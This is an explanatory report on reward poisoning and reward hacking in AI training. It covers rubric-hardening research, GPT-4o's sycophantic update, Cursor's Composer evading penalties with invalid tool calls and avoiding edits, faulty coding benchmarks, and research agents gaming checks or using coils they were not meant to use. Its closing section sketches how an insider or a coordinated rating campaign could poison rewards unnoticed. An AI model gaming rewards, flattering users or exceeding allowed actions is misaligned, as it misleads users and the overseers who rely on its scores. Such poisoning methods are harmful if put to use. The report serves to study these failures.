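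In each round, one language model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. The usual judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the faulty answer now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. The process runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

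The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, counting how often the better answer scored higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.09%, against 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. The improvement did not come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out faulty answers, the average fell to 71.69%, and the rubrics did worse than the single-attempt ones on two of the nine sets. Repairs for imaginary defects can penalise good answers. The benefit also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On the same group of tests, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

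The researchers then trained three small language models with rubrics from RubricArmor and four other methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, so its advantage doesn't come only from longer answers, which Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics encouraged. Yang and colleagues fairly describe this as indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and models in other experiments have learned to mislead it. The researchers also acknowledge that a mistake by the quality judge can end up in the rubric.

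RubricArmor is a promising way to find missing criteria, but it requires many language model calls for each rubric. The experiments did not include deliberately altered rubrics. The method might expose an altered rubric that gives full marks to one-word replies, as long as the attacker can't also change the quality judge's instructions.

### Why rubrics are hard to measure

Most of the theory of reward poisoning starts from the size of a change, such as the 4.1 difference when the garden penalty is cut from 8 to 3.9. Changes to a rubric's numerical weights can be measured this way, but changes to its wording can't. Deleting "not" from a criterion changes one word and reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole rubric in plainer language changes most of the words and may not affect a single score. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the reward, and there is no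 obvious way to cap changes to the wording or calculate the size of an attack.

A range check doesn't help either, though it would have caught the reward of −20 in the driving example. A judge with an altered rubric still gives scores on the usual scale or picks one of two answers, so no individual result looks impossible.

A rubric's wording doesn't fully determine the scores, even when nobody has changed it. Shan and Shao note that qualities such as helpfulness depend on what a particular user needs. Even with written descriptions of each performance level, rankings by language models agree only moderately with people's, at 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The effective meaning of a criterion can also change during training while its text stays the same, for instance because developers update the judge. An auditor who finds an odd score may have trouble telling whether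 the rubric was changed or is ambiguous.

Instead of comparing texts, developers can compare what the judge does with them. Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again later:

drift = 1 − correlation between the later scores and the first ones

They designed this for criteria whose meaning shifts during training, and they say that nobody has yet validated it. The same calculation could compare an old rubric with a new one if the judge stays the same, but the result would depend heavily on which answers are scored. If every answer contains a dosage warning, deleting the criterion that rewards the warning lowers every score by 3 points, so the correlation remains perfect and the measured drift is zero. To detect the deletion, the set also needs answers without the warning.

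The measured failure rate of rubrics depends on how the checker is set up. Qin and colleagues tested one model's rubrics for their 45 hardest questions. They kept the attacking answers and their scores unchanged and varied only the set-up of the checker that flags answers with unsupported claims. The failure rate was 33.3% with the first version, 75.6% with the second and 66.7% with the third. The second and third versions flagged all 15 of the answers that the first had flagged, so those cases are the best supported. But all three versions relied on the same answer keys, so an error in a key would affect all three results.

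## Reward failures observed in systems in use

When a commercial system goes wrong, there is usually no matching system trained on true rewards to compare it with, and most of the evidence comes from the company that made the mistake. Accounts of these failures tend to be more reliable about what the system did than about why it did it.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

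OpenAI published its explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

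In the medical rubric, extra points for brevity similarly outweighed the dosage warning. The main signal could favour frank answers as strongly as before, so an auditor who checked only that signal would find nothing wrong.

If the explanation is right, the update accidentally loosened a constraint on sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the company says the reward had enforced that limit until the update.

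The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and gives no reward values. It also doesn't report training a model without the new signal, which would have separated that signal's effect from the effects of the other changes. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the later account but isn't independent support, because it comes from the same company. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it.

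OpenAI has explained in more detail why it released the model. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A bias in those ratings that raised the model's reward would therefore also have improved its trial results.

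### A missing penalty in a coding assistant

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, also trains on its users' behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards. Cursor can collect the responses, retrain the model, test it and release the new version in about five hours.

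Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because an invalid call never brought a negative reward.

Ordinary training could produce this behavior, although Jackson and colleagues write as though the model worked it out and did it deliberately. On a hard task, most valid attempts earn a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls are discarded from the training data, so they receive no such penalty and take up a growing share of what the model does. The developers fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

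A filter that looks like routine data cleaning removed the penalty. This could happen even if the reward formula was correct, so someone who audited only the formula would have missed the problem.

Part of the reward for the model Composer depended on the edits it made to a user's code. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

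These cases are fairly well documented, with a specific mechanism and repair for the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how common those calls became. They argue less convincingly that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. A programmer soon finds out whether an edit works, but someone who enjoys flattery may never give a flattering answer a bad rating, as OpenAI's trial suggests.

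### How often coding tests are wrong

Developers seldom publish the tests they use to train coding models, so the best public evidence about errors in them comes from benchmarks, which use similar tests to measure finished models.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

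In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't given in the problem, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, not counting any faults among the 362 problems outside the audit. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid, and notes that the figure depends on how strictly one judges them.

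The choice of problems also affects which errors an audit can find. A sample of failures is likely to include problems whose tests reject correct solutions, but it would probably leave out problems whose tests accept wrong ones, because lenient tests make problems look easy. The audit is therefore good evidence of overly strict grading but provides little evidence about lenient grading.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for an earlier benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew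 its recommendation.

Some of these tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The reviewing agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The engineers' figure is more than twice the agents', which suggests that lenient tests are hard to identify even when experts are looking for them.

### What such tests would do to training

Most of the faults in the two audits make correct work fail, which is the opposite of constraint loosening.

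A strict test can still corrupt a reward by rejecting correct solutions. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and four are correct, but only one happens to use the function name the test requires. GRPO gives that solution the same large weight as an isolated false pass, while the other three correct solutions count as failures, like the four wrong ones. Training then favours guessing or remembering the name over fixing the bug. Models may be able to remember it, since every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

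If all eight solutions to a problem fail, the developers have only wasted some computation. The usual selection of problems by success rate would remove many impossible problems, but it would keep a problem with a lenient test that the model passes half the time.

This is only indirect evidence about training, because OpenAI audited tests that measure models, and the tests that companies train on could be better or worse. However, engineers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified by hand and still missed many faults. The tasks in a much larger training set are unlikely to have been checked as carefully.

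Graders can also accept work that is correct but obtained in the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The tests rightly passed the copied fixes because they worked, but the task didn't limit where a solution could come from.

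### Flawed scores and missing limits in research systems

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues collected anecdotes that include failures of both kinds. Most of the anecdotes come from research projects, not products. The collectors asked for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

The clearest example of a flawed score comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent the task of finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, more often than any earlier method. The researchers had the complete games to examine, so there is little doubt about how it did this. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to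 the agent looked like the Oracle, and the game's check recorded a success.

In a project with the Swiss Plasma Center, researchers trained an agent to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds on the real machine, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils designed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The reward was sound, but the researchers had not restricted which coils the agent could use. A human engineer would have known to avoid these. The physicists asked the team never to run that controller again, and the team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it. This is a first-hand account from an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, not a measurement of the strain.

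In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. Baker and colleagues fixed both the environment, by adding boundary walls, and the reward, by adding a penalty for straying too far.

### A habit that took months to trace

The NetHack agent's designers found the fault by watching it play. A fault in a widely used chatbot can be much harder to trace, even when its effects are obvious.

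OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but didn't find it alarming. The increase continued with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Answers with that setting were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

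OpenAI had trained the personality with its own reward signal, which unintentionally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets the researchers audited, the signal tended to score answers containing these words higher than other answers to the same task.

The reward signal applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. The company suggests a loop in which the reward encourages the model to use creature words, the model's answers become examples for further training, and those examples strengthen the habit.

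This is the best-supported explanation in any of the company accounts, because OpenAI compared the suspected reward's scores for answers with and without the words. The evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the other is weaker, because the company doesn't report retraining a model without the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures. Correcting a reward doesn't remove its effects from data that an affected model has written.

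### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

None of these accounts reports an attacker, but that is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, partly because an attack could look like any of these failures.

An employee who wanted a more flattering chatbot could have proposed the same thumbs-up signal and pointed to the same encouraging trial results. Someone who wanted to plant a verbal habit could have built a personality reward that slightly favoured certain words. Intention separates a poisoner's edit from a design error, so investigators could not tell which had occurred from the reward or the model's answers. They would need records of who made each change and what that person knew. In the goblin case, people with full access to the rewards took months to find the cause of a conspicuous habit, and a poisoner would presumably choose a less noticeable one.

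Attackers can poison a reward through user feedback without inside access. Suppose 1,000 people each rate ten answers in a coordinated campaign. Their 10,000 ratings would be only 1% of a million ratings. But if they all rated answers on one obscure subject that normally gets 5,000 ratings, they would supply two-thirds of the feedback on it. Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor Jackson and colleagues' account of Composer describes any screening for coordinated ratings, though the companies may well do it without saying so.

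Outsiders can't check whether a system's rewards have been poisoned, because developers rarely publish reward data. A company that discovered an attack might also keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid helping the next attacker. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned the rewards of a commercial system, and a 20% chance that the public would hear about it if they had. Hearing no reports would then lower the probability of poisoning only to about 8%.
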